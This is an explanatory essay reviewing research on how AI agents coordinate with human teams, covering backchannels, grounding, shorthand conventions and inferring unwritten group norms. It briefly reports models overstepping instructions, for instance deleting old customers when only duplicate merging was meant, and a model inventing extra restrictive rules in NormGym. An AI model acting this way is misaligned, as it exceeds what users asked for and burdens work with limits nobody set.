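Low interdependence can work well. Two cooks in a large kitchen, for example, may do best by making separate soups. But it hurts the team when passing things along would be faster, or when a person sets out an onion and waits for a partner that never picks it up. It also makes a high score less useful to a buyer or manager judging an agent, because the same agent could fail badly in a kitchen where the players have to pass things to each other. Training seems able to reduce the problem. In early experiments, Biswas and colleagues rewarded agents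 for constructive interdependence, and the agents then cooperated more without scoring any worse.

Sheng and Paleja took a similar approach to teams of three. During training, their agent earned extra reward for actions that made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely within the next few steps. It also learned to recognise a group's pattern of teamwork from recent moves, and to steer the group towards patterns that had earned high scores before. These abilities resemble the anticipation and dynamic adjustment in Rico and colleagues' definition of tacit coordination. Thirty people then played in teams of two humans and one agent, and teams did better with this agent than with agents trained by other methods. The study didn't show how the agent compares with a third human player.

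### Do people know what an agent knows?

To include an AI teammate in a team's transactive memory, people have to judge what the AI has read, what it can work out and what they must tell it. The experiments give only indirect evidence of how well people do this.

In an earlier experiment that Cooke and colleagues describe in the same report, twenty crews flew the simulated drone, each with a human novice as pilot. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in half the crews that their pilot was a computer program, and told the rest that the pilot was a person at another site. The two groups scored almost the same, 256 and 259. But people who believed they were working with a program agreed more strongly that the pilot was a good team member, and were keener to have the same pilot again. By the last mission they also reported a lighter workload. Members of their crews made more suggestions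 to one another, 696 against 511, though chance could explain that difference over all the missions.

The pilots in the two groups were equally inexperienced, so the label must have affected people's opinion of them. But when asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90 per cent of those told it was a program said yes. The researchers note that the question itself may have revealed that the pilot was human. They had also meant to test what members understood about teamwork, which would have come closer to transactive memory, but problems in collecting the data left them with nothing useful to report.

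Team members' sense of how well they understand each other may not help them correct a misunderstanding. In the emergency-response experiment, how strongly members felt they shared an understanding did not predict how well the team performed. The Overcooked results suggest that this may be because a team can score well when a person quietly does most of the work, so the score doesn't reveal that the agent isn't cooperating.

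The later drone crews were told in their instructions how to write to the synthetic pilot, so they knew about its main weakness in reading before the first mission. Other users of AI may not have this advantage. The experiment can't show how long the crews would have taken to discover the weakness themselves, or how many messages would have failed in the meantime.

### Current models as teammates

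The synthetic pilot and the Overcooked agents are far less capable than today's language models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) tested 19 current models on 240 tasks drawn from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. Each model did a task alone with all the facts, then in a team where everyone behaved well, and then in a team where one member created a problem, for instance by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a key fact. Only tasks that the model could solve alone counted towards its score, so the result reflects teamwork more than general ability.

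Every model passed most of the tasks when its teammates behaved well. When one teammate created a problem, scores fell by 20.2 points (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) to 46.6 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The teammate that caused the problem followed a script of fixed lines and the others were smaller language models, so none of the teammates were people. A human team would also lose points if a colleague held back a fact, so the drop does not measure how much worse a model is than a human teammate.

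The results differ greatly across parts of teamwork. The table shows average scores, calculated from Wu and colleagues' results, for five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| What the model has to do | Leading models | Open-weight models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Report misconduct | 100 | 78 |
| Resist unsafe pressure | 96 | 75 |
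| Seek and share information | 88 | 30 |
| Keep the team on track | 83 | 53 |
| Check and repair inherited work | 81 | 45 |
| Act on a need that nobody has assigned | 73 | 16 |
| Bring an upset colleague back into the work | 45 | 9 |
| Handle conflict | 16 | 25 |

The conflict scores need careful reading because a model loses points for giving in to a pushy negotiating partner, even though the resulting deals usually kept most of the value available to the two sides together. The rows on information and unassigned needs are more relevant to tacit coordination. In the information tasks, a teammate holds the decisive fact without realising that it matters, and the model has to keep asking until it comes out. The leading models do this well, but the tasks test pulling information rather than pushing it. Acting on an unassigned need is closer to what the synthetic pilot lacked. Even the leading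 models scored between 54 and 87 on this, and two of the open-weight models scored zero.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of several users a separate agent and made the agents share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Some teams of agents could exchange messages and others could not. For comparison, a single agent served all the users. These teams contained no people either, and their members had no common goal beyond what their users' requests allowed, so they differ from a drone crew.

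When the agents shared a computing budget, silent teams did much worse than teams that could talk. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, teams that could talk achieved 30 per cent and silent teams 7 per cent. In the clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 per cent of the time and talking teams 70 per cent. The clinic's agents could all read and write shared notes on the patients, which let them coordinate without messages. How much a team loses by not talking therefore depends partly on how much of one another's work its members can see.

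Messages did not always lead to action, either. In the clinic scenarios where information about a patient arrived in pieces, Opus 5 teams failed to book some urgent patients in time. For 80 per cent of those patients, some agent on the team eventually had all the facts. Larger teams also had a problem with the computing budget. As teams using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues explicitly told the clinic's agents to insist on a same-day booking, to use information from any caller and to book before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent.

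Some of the early agents' faults have therefore largely gone, but others remain. Current models can read ordinary messages, so a crew would no longer need to put every detail into a single message, and the best models are good at asking for information they lack. They are less dependable when they have to act without being asked, and a model can have the relevant facts and still not use them. Their timing is harder to judge, because the tasks of Wu and colleagues run for three to eight rounds of conversation, whereas a drone pilot's message is useless if it arrives after the aircraft has passed the target. Tests with software partners also do not show how well a model would follow a human navigator who, like those in the earlier drone crews, leaves out what a colleague should be able to infer.

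## How do people show that they understand each other, and can an AI do it?

A navigator who leaves something out of a message relies on the pilot to ask if the message isn't clear. People constantly take this risk in conversation because they can usually tell within seconds whether the other person is following. They see a nod or a puzzled look, or notice that an expected "mm-hm" didn't come. A chatbot gives no such signals while someone is typing. Some newer speech models can listen and speak at the same time, so in principle they could give these signals.

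### What a listener contributes

In 1970, the linguist Victor Yngve described what he called the "back channel", through which the person who has the turn receives short messages such as "uh-huh" without giving it up. He pointed out that both people are therefore speaking and listening at once, whereas the usual model of communication at the time had a single channel between sender and receiver that only one person could use at a time. He thought these messages helped people monitor how well the communication was going.

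*Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) cites several experiments on listener feedback. People who gave instructions over an intercom used more words when researchers reduced or removed the listener's feedback, and speakers in a similar task did the same when the feedback was delayed. When people summarised a film, listeners who could respond understood the summary better.

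In those experiments, the listener needed the information for a task or a test. Bavelas and colleagues asked whether listeners matter even when they have nothing to contribute. They had students tell someone they had never met about a close call, such as a narrowly avoided accident. They distinguished generic responses, such as a nod or "mhm", which would suit almost any story, from specific responses, which fit what the speaker is saying at that moment. For example, a listener gives a specific response by looking frightened on hearing that a stranger ordered the speaker into a car.

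In the first experiment, with 39 pairs, attentive listeners either just listened or prepared to summarise or retell the story. Distracted listeners had to work out how many days remained until Christmas while the speaker talked. In the first minute, attentive listeners gave an average of 13.3 generic and 3.8 specific responses, while distracted listeners gave 6.1 and 0.3. Raters who could not see the listener scored the storytelling at 3.10 out of 5 with attentive listeners and 2.15 with distracted ones, although the plots were about equally good.

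The speakers in this experiment knew what their listeners were doing, so they may not have bothered to tell the story well. In the second experiment, with 24 pairs, Bavelas and colleagues kept the listener's task secret. Half the listeners pressed a hidden button at every word beginning with "t", so they looked at the speaker and listened closely but did not follow the story. Their generic responses fell by only a fifth, but their specific responses almost disappeared, from 2.2 a minute to fewer than one every ten minutes. The stories told to them also ended worse, with an average of 2.25 faults out of a possible three, such as stopping abruptly or rambling on, compared with 0.4 for stories told to ordinary listeners. One skilled storyteller, a logger who had outrun a falling tree, got only a slight nod and a smile at the climax. He then lost his fluency, repeated himself and explained why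 the tree had been dangerous.

Bavelas and colleagues could not confirm statistically that the missing responses caused the poor endings. A dull story also draws fewer responses, so each affects the other. Telling a stranger a story is also very different from planning an operation or a drone flight. But the listeners who counted words are a useful comparison for AI systems, because they kept saying "mhm" at the right moments without following what the speaker meant.

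The word and tone of a backchannel matter as well as its timing. In *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning*, Qian and Skantze (2026) note that "yeah!" and "yeah?" mean different things. They trained a system to match points in telephone calls with the backchannels people had given there. With their best language model, the system ranked the correct backchannel in the top tenth of candidates 39.9 per cent of the time when it had the text of only the previous turn, and 49.8 per cent when it had five turns. A listener choosing a fitting response therefore draws on more than the last turn.

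### Why the same signal costs more in some media

In Clark and Brennan's theory of grounding, people need these signals because saying something is only half of a contribution to a conversation. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Until that evidence comes, the speaker can't be sure whether the listener didn't notice the utterance, misheard it, heard the words but missed the meaning, or understood.

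Partners look for evidence that they understand each other well enough for their current purposes, and the amount they need varies. A nod is enough for gossip. In a study of British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan describe, callers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time, because one wrong digit would have made the number useless.

The medium determines which kinds of evidence are cheap to give. The table shows some of the differences that Clark and Brennan list.

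| | Face to face | Telephone | Keyboard chat | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners can see each other | Yes | No | No | No |
| Partners can hear each other | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Messages arrive as the sender produces them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both can send at once | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Partners can reread messages | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The sender can revise before sending | No | No | No | Yes |

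On the telephone, a listener can say "okay" at the right moment without interrupting, but in keyboard chat an "okay" is hard to time and may disrupt the other person's typing. Clark and Brennan therefore expect people to say more in each turn when they type. They cite an experiment by Philip Cohen (1984) in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, a tutor would mention a small blue cap, wait for the student's "yep", and then say where it went. By keyboard, tutors described the cap and gave the instruction in one message, so a student who had picked up the wrong part might not find out until after fitting it.

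In turn-by-turn chat, a language model and its user have little chance to signal understanding or confusion during each other's turns. The model normally receives nothing until the user presses "send", so if the second sentence of a long message rests on a wrong assumption, the user writes the rest before finding out. The user can usually stop the model's reply but can't easily acknowledge it midway, because a typed "mm-hm" is a new message that the model will answer.

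Written chat partly makes up for this. Users can revise a message before sending it and reread the answer, which usually comes within seconds. Clark and Brennan regard a relevant next turn as very good evidence of understanding, so a user who writes short messages can check the model's understanding often. The missing signals should matter more when someone is explaining something long or complicated, and in speech, where people are used to getting them.

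### Speech models that can listen while they talk

Many voice assistants work like written chat, waiting for the user to finish before they answer. A full-duplex speech model keeps processing incoming sound while it speaks, so it could say "mm-hm" without taking the turn.

In *DUPLEXACT*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models use this ability. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, has 4,691 test cases, just over half of them from recordings of real conversations. It covers eight actions, including waiting through a pause, giving a backchannel and stopping when the user interrupts. They tested ten open models that anyone can download and four commercial ones, all in the versions available in September 2026.

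To score backchannels, Dong and colleagues play a speech model a recording of someone talking and take its first utterance of three words or fewer during that speech. A language model classifies the transcript of this utterance as a real backchannel or the beginning of a longer reply. Another model then classifies the audio as affirmative, like "mhm", or uncertain, like "hmm?". The speech model passes only if the type fits the situation, but it may respond at any point while the person is talking.

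The table compares this score with how often the models stayed silent when the speaker paused or kept talking.

| Model | Waits for the speaker (%) | Gives a fitting backchannel (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (OpenAI) | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Grok Voice (xAI) | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Google) | 98.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime (Alibaba) | 89.3 | 3.8 |
| Moshi (open) | 82.2 | 6.2 |
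| Raon-SpeechChat (open) | 51.7 | 31.0 |

The commercial models usually waited for the person to finish but gave almost no backchannels. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed one of about 400 backchannel cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live passed four. A model could score well on both skills, because an utterance of up to three words did not count as a failure to wait. But Raon-SpeechChat, the best model at giving backchannels, was among the worst at waiting. It started a longer reply in nearly half of the cases where it should have let the person go on.

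Dong and colleagues report no human score for comparison. A person would not pass every case either, because listeners differ in how often they respond and some would nod instead. But ordinary human variation is very unlikely to explain a score of 1 per cent, because the real recordings come from moments when a human listener did give a backchannel. The attentive listeners in Bavelas and colleagues' first experiment also responded in some way about every 3.5 seconds.

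Uncertain backchannels, such as "hmm?", are the signals that would help most, but they were also the rarest. Three of the four commercial models never gave one where it was called for, and the fourth, Qwen's, did so in 1 per cent of cases. Without one, the speaker learns of a misunderstanding only from the model's answer, if at all.

The benchmark also tests the reverse, when the model is speaking and the user gives the signal. A quick "yeah, yeah" can mean that the user has understood and the model should wrap up. A doubtful "hmm?" can mean that the model should explain more simply. On average, the ten models that could take this part of the test correctly kept talking through these signals 85 to 89 per cent of the time. But when the signal called for a change, they then shortened the answer only 4.5 per cent of the time and simplified it only 5.7 per cent of the time.

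Some of these cues are ambiguous, and a human speaker might also take "I see" as encouragement to continue. But the models did much better when users interrupted to make the same request in words, for example by saying they just wanted the takeaway. When Grok Voice resumed speaking after such an interruption, it wrapped up properly 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 19.4 per cent after a backchannel. The figures for Qwen's model were 82.2 and 2.5 per cent. These models can evidently shorten an answer, but they rarely do so on a tacit signal. Dong and colleagues suggest that composing a new reply is easier for the models than changing one they are still giving.

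Dong and colleagues also tested whether the models would interrupt when a speaker needed help or was about to do something dangerous. A good colleague would do so at once. Grok Voice never did, and the other commercial models did in 1.8 to 8.8 per cent of cases. Moshi interrupted 67.5 per cent of the time, but none of its interruptions gave the help or warning the speaker needed.

### Training a model to time its "mm-hm"

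Raon-SpeechChat's developers trained it specifically to give backchannels, which suggests that other models could learn to as well. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-Duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that requires fewer resources and works with existing speech models. The researchers attached a small network to each of two models, PersonaPlex and F-Actor. Several times a second, this network uses the speech model's internal activity to estimate the probability that a person would begin a backchannel in the next instant. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system makes the speech model start one, and the speech model generates the word. Lowering the threshold produces more backchannels.

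Züfle and colleagues then took 35 short clips of human conversation, each with one backchannel, and made three versions of each. One kept the original backchannel, one replaced it with a backchannel produced by PersonaPlex with the added network, and one moved the original to a random point. Twelve people rated how appropriate the backchannels were from 1 to 5. The model's backchannels averaged 4.37 and the original human ones 4.34, a difference that chance could easily explain. The randomly placed ones averaged significantly lower, at 3.77, but that is still a fairly good score, so raters seem to tolerate a badly timed "yeah" in a short clip.

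The method also made PersonaPlex more likely to start talking when the speaker paused. In a separate test with natural recordings, the original model did so in 44 per cent of pauses, compared with 63 per cent once the added network was set to match the human rate of backchannels. F-Actor stayed at about 30 per cent, so the problem may be avoidable. If it isn't, some users may prefer a silent listener to one that says "uh-huh" but interrupts more often.

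### Is an "mm-hm" evidence of understanding?

An "mm-hm" is weak evidence of understanding, even from a person. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who accepts what the speaker said may have misunderstood it without noticing, or may be pretending to understand. In *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation*, Collins, Minson and colleagues (2023) found that people can successfully feign attention. Speakers overestimated how attentive their listeners were, and so did outside observers, so the mistake isn't limited to people absorbed in what they are saying.

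The signal is still useful between colleagues because it usually accompanies understanding. Most people who say "mm-hm" are listening, and most who are lost will eventually say so. With a machine, whether the signal accompanies understanding depends on how its developers trained it. Züfle and colleagues trained their network to predict when a person would give a backchannel, without checking during training whether the model had understood. To teach the speech models to produce backchannels reliably, they copied extra ones from elsewhere in the recordings into places where the listener had been silent and the other person kept talking. The internal activity that the network takes as input may well contain information about the meaning of the speech, so its signals could reflect understanding to some degree. The ratings can't show whether they do, since a listener who was counting words might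 also have scored well.

Dong and colleagues come closer to testing understanding, because they also check what the model says next. When Raon-SpeechChat gave a fitting backchannel, what it said next was consistent with that backchannel only 43.5 per cent of the time. In the other cases it contradicted the backchannel or said nothing more. A stricter test would be to garble part of what the speaker says, or make it contradict something said earlier, and measure whether the model switches from "mm-hm" to "hmm?".

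Until a model passes such a test, having it produce a convincing "mm-hm" could do harm, because the sound gives speakers a reason to move on when they might have stopped to check after a silence. A specific response is safer evidence of understanding because it is hard to produce without following the content. A next turn that restates the plan or acts on it correctly is also safer evidence, and language models can already provide that in writing.

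### Checking understanding in writing

A language model can check its understanding by asking a question or stating its assumptions. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) reviews how often models do this. It cites a study by Shaikh and colleagues (2024), who had language models write the next turn in existing dialogues. The models produced fewer acknowledgements, clarifying questions and other grounding acts than people had, and appeared to presume that common ground already existed.

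Models have changed a great deal since 2024, but research from 2025 and 2026 cited by Lindley and colleagues still finds gaps. Models can fail to ask clarifying questions, and they don't consistently state their assumptions. They may also clear up an ambiguous phrase but miss a deeper disagreement about the task. For example, a model asked to clean up a customer list might check which of two files the manager means, but still delete old customers when the manager only wanted duplicates merged.

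This seems to conflict with the leading models' high scores for seeking information in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The difference may be that in those tests the model has to notice a missing fact, whereas in the customer list example nothing appears to be missing. The model and the manager each have an interpretation that makes sense, so neither has a reason to ask.

People contribute to the problem by giving models little feedback, and what they give is often poor, as shown in research by Sharma and colleagues (2026) that Lindley and colleagues cite. When a user corrects a model's draft without telling it, the model gets no sign that it misunderstood. Lindley and colleagues also point out that giving people and agents access to the same information doesn't guarantee that they can act on it together. A plan may stay in a shared folder after the team has stopped following it, and an agent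 can't tell this from the text alone, a weakness that notes and instruction files for agents share.

### Do partners develop a shorthand?

Once partners agree on what a description refers to, they can shorten it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs showed how this happens in an experiment with eight pairs of students. A screen separated the partners, who each had a set of the same 12 abstract figures made from simple shapes. One student described the figures in order so that the other could arrange their own set to match. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

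In the first round, one director described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round, the director had shortened this to "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and went from 3.7 turns per figure to about one. Matchers asked for a fuller description of 36 per cent of the figures at first and only 3 per cent at the end. The short descriptions worked, as the students placed just 2 per cent of the figures wrongly.

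The transcripts contain about 1,220 words per pair, counting both partners. That is less than half of the roughly 2,950 words a director alone would have spoken if they had kept using 41 words per figure.

Speakers seem to need the listener's responses in order to shorten their descriptions. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a 1964 experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer in which speakers did so only if the listener could talk back. A speaker can safely shorten a description once the partner has accepted it, but can't know that the partner has accepted it without hearing a response.

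Other researchers have found the same pattern many times. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes one pair who needed 54 words for a figure in the first round, 11 in the third and 4 in the sixth. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) reports an experiment with 151 pairs, who became quicker and more accurate with figures they had discussed repeatedly. They improved less with other figures, so general practice at the game doesn't explain the gain. The wording a pair settled on also influenced how they described figures they had never discussed.

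Language models behaved differently in early tests. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which Hua and Artzi tested image-processing language models in a game of this kind. The models were nearly as good as people at picking the right image from a shortened description, but had trouble shortening their own descriptions. A person working with such a model could therefore abbreviate and still be understood, but would keep receiving long messages.

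Training can change this. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes models trained to communicate both successfully and briefly. In games with human listeners, the models shortened their descriptions of photographs by 41 per cent from start to finish, while the listeners' success rose by 16 per cent. With abstract figures like those in the 1986 experiment, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. Before this training, the models seem to have lacked an incentive to be brief more than the ability. That fits the theory of least joint effort, since a model doesn't get tired of writing long messages and the effort falls on the person who has to read them.

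Results from 2026 suggest that models without such training still don't develop a shorthand the way people do. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports tests with 45 pairs of agents built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The agents succeeded at the game but didn't form conceptual pacts, which are agreements between particular partners on how to describe something. People shortened their descriptions the second time they mentioned an object, but the agents did so only slightly. This difference was already visible at the first repetition, so it can't be explained by the agents having fewer chances to mention the same object again.

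*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models. In a version of the same game with abstract figures, people formed conventions with people and models with models, but people and models did not form them with each other. The two studies' results for pairs of models thus seem to conflict, perhaps because the studies tested different models or set different standards for a convention. The result for mixed pairs matters more for human-AI teams, and in those pairs both partners could form conventions with their own kind but still failed to form them together. The models trained for brevity did form conventions with human listeners, so this failure is probably a limitation of current training that developers could remove.

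How much a team loses in the meantime depends on the work. A few extra words per reference hardly matter when a model writes a report that someone reads once. In a fast exchange like the drone crew's, where the same targets and settings come up repeatedly, a partner that never shortens its references takes up time the others need for the task.

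## Can an AI work out a group's unwritten rules?

Two partners develop their shorthand together, but a group's unwritten norms are usually older than its newest member. The newcomer has to learn them from what the others do and what they object to. A surgical trainee, for instance, has to notice whether juniors call the surgeon "Prof." An AI teammate that can't learn this way needs someone to write the norms down, but people may not think to mention a rule they follow out of habit.

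### Knowing, following and inferring

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, count a shared pattern of behaviour as a norm only if the group's members keep it going by how they react to one another, and if similar groups could have settled on something else. If all the animals in a dry landscape drink at the same pool only because there is no other, their shared habit is not a norm. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages where landowners and labourers shared the harvest. Almost everyone in a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farms, so a newcomer would have had to learn them from the villagers.

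Some norms, including many dress codes and greetings, have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call these "silly rules" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*. Such rules may still help a group, because each time someone follows or breaks one, the others can see whether the group still enforces its rules. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes a computer simulation in which having enough silly rules, if they took little effort to follow, helped groups hold together when their members began to doubt that the group could enforce its important rules.

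Silly rules are also useful to researchers, because a language model can't have learned a newly invented rule from its training text. They help separate three abilities: knowing widespread norms, such as queueing; following a norm that someone states; and inferring a local norm from what people do and object to. Anagnou and Salge cite research in which language models detected breaches of norms as well as people do, but a model can pass a test on familiar norms by drawing on its training text.

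Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call the ability to infer local norms and act on them "normative competence". In a research agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define it as detecting social sanctions, working out which behaviour provoked them, and adjusting later behaviour accordingly. A sanction here is any reaction that penalises someone, from a frown to exclusion from the group.

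### A hidden rule in a simulated café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tests normative competence. A newcomer enters a simulated public place, such as a café, bank or library, drawn as a grid. It is one of six to ten figures in orange, green or blue shirts, each with its own errand. At each step, a figure can move in one of four directions or wait. The newcomer's errand has two parts, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

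The community has one hidden rule. A figure can break it, but a red cross visible to everyone then marks the offender for one step. The newcomer gains 10 points for each part of its errand and loses 20 for each breach. Li and colleagues wrote 50 rules in four families. Access rules limit where anyone may go, and procedure rules limit how or when a figure may act. Coordination rules set the shape of a queue, and allocation rules govern who gets which seat, door or space.

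The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. On each step, the model that controls it receives a picture of the scene and a list of everyone's positions. The model chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the rule, with a confidence score. At least one of the other figures ignores the rule, so the newcomer may see the group sanction someone else.

The model can then no longer revise its final guess. It runs three new errands in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen before. Li and colleagues arrange every errand so that the most direct route breaks the rule. If the rule forbids the bottom door, for example, they tell the newcomer to sit near that door before leaving. A model that takes the shortest path without accounting for the rule will fail.

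To pass, the newcomer has to finish both parts of the errand without a breach, which Li and colleagues call joint success. Simpler agents that they trained by trial and error, without a language model, show why the measure needs both conditions. When breaches and collisions carried no penalty, one of these agents completed every errand in the café but avoided breaches only 6.7 per cent of the time. An agent can break few rules by standing still, but it then leaves its errands unfinished. When breaches and collisions were penalised, the same agent waited on more than half of its steps and reached only about a tenth of its goals.

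The table gives the percentage of café tests that ended in joint success.

| Family and example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | Best human result per rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Access: leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure: never move on two steps in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination: queue one step to the left of the counter, then straight back | 66.7 | 20.8 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
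| Allocation: orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 30.3 | 48.5 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All rules | 55.3 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 55.3 per cent, although it reached 95.7 per cent of its goals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came second, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came third with 24 per cent. Four small open-weight models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent. Opus 5 still scored 51.3 per cent in unfamiliar places, so what it had learned was not tied to the café's layout.

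When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the rule, its score on the same kind of errand rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, so it could follow most of these rules well but had often failed to work them out. Li and colleagues did not report this comparison for Opus 5, whose failures may have a different mix of causes.

The human figure of 88 per cent reflects only the best performance on each rule, which Li and colleagues reported because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. Fifty people each tried two rules from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each rule. A typical person may have done considerably worse, and keeping the best of four attempts would raise a model's score too. The comparison shows that at least some people can infer most of these rules in the time allowed, but not how far the models fall short of an ordinary newcomer.

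### Learning from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues also tracked how the models' guesses changed during the 200 steps. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each guess against the true rule, and human raters mostly agreed with a sample of its ratings. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the rule and being sanctioned for it.

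The guesses improved most after the model itself broke the rule. They improved less after it saw another figure get a red cross, and hardly at all after it saw others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that figures must keep at least a certain distance from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Between steps 40 and 96, other figures came within that distance 173 times without being sanctioned. The model kept its guess until step 96, when it was sanctioned itself. Most people in the study said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

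Learning only from personal mistakes would be hard on a team, because a new colleague would have to break each norm at least once. A colleague who watches others can learn from seeing someone else reprimanded. The weaker models in the test also got in the way, so the other figures needed more steps to finish their errands.

Some of this difference may come from how the test presents the evidence. When the newcomer breaks the rule, the breach is written in the prompt and kept in the model's memory. Another figure's sanction appears only in the picture, as a small red cross that lasts one step. The memory lists where the other figures stood over the last ten steps, but not which of them received a cross. A model could therefore fail to use other figures' sanctions because it overlooked or lost them, not because it couldn't reason from them. Repeating the test with everyone's sanctions written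 out would show whether this is the case.

A single acceptable move also rules out fewer possibilities than a sanction does, so it should change a guess less. That doesn't explain why 173 acceptable moves left GPT-5.6 Sol's belief unchanged, but most of them were probably no longer in its memory by then.

The models also invented rules. Opus 5's final guesses often contained four or more separate rules, and 43 per cent of all the rules it stated had no basis in the true one. In one case, it correctly described how the queue bent to the left, but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. An agent with such beliefs could put effort into avoiding things that nobody minds. It may never find out that it is wrong, because nobody penalises a figure for being too careful.

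Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether another figure's move broke the rule raised its accuracy on new rules from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50, but left its joint success in the full test at zero. When they also trained it to choose acceptable moves of its own, joint success rose to 13.7 per cent, but watching the other figures still hardly changed its guesses. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

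In some ways, the test is easier than joining a real group. The models are told that a norm may apply and asked to infer it. There is only one rule, it never changes, and a visible mark immediately follows every breach. Colleagues in an office or on a software project are more likely to go quiet, or to mention the problem a week later. But real norms usually make more sense than the ones in the test, so a newcomer can guess many of them from general knowledge. Newer models than those Li and colleagues tested, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, could also score higher.

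### Copying a habit along with the rule

A newcomer who watches a group closely may also mistake personal habits for rules. A colleague may write every message in lower case without expecting anyone else to. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell such habits from rules. In the experiment, a small group of agents discusses hard exam questions in writing. The group has an arbitrary rule, such as beginning every message with the made-up word "gramblix" or including a smiley. When a newcomer breaks the rule, the others reply only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning.

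This is closer to how people sanction one another, because the reply doesn't reveal what was wrong. Newcomers given only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to pick up the rule, even when the newcomer was a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a second model, which studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's drafts to fit. The newcomer followed the rule 68.5 per cent of the time when the second model was Google's Gemma 4 31B, 35.8 per cent when it was Qwen3 8B and 34.5 per cent when it was GPT-5 Nano.

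The newcomer's success also depended on the kind of rule. It did fairly well when it only had to insert a symbol or a fixed phrase, but when a rule required a word to appear an exact number of times, it complied in only 17.2 per cent of cases. Some of those failures may have come from miscounting rather than faulty inference, since a model that has worked out that every message must contain "true" exactly twice still has to keep count while writing about something else.

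Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. In one example, the real rule was to include a particular symbol, but the second model described it as also requiring a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", which were all personal habits.

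Copying everything can make sense, because a newcomer who can't yet tell rules from habits stays out of trouble by copying both. Children do this too, but they copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. To test whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the others long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the models, the newcomers' accuracy on the questions and their rate of following the rule both fell by more than half.

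Li and colleagues got a better result with a stronger model. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other figures an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight. On one of the other two, it interpreted the pauses as queueing and right of way, and missed the real rule, that a door was off limits. Because the test used only rules the model had already followed perfectly, it was easier than that of Wynn and colleagues, and it doesn't show how often a habit would mislead the model about a harder rule.

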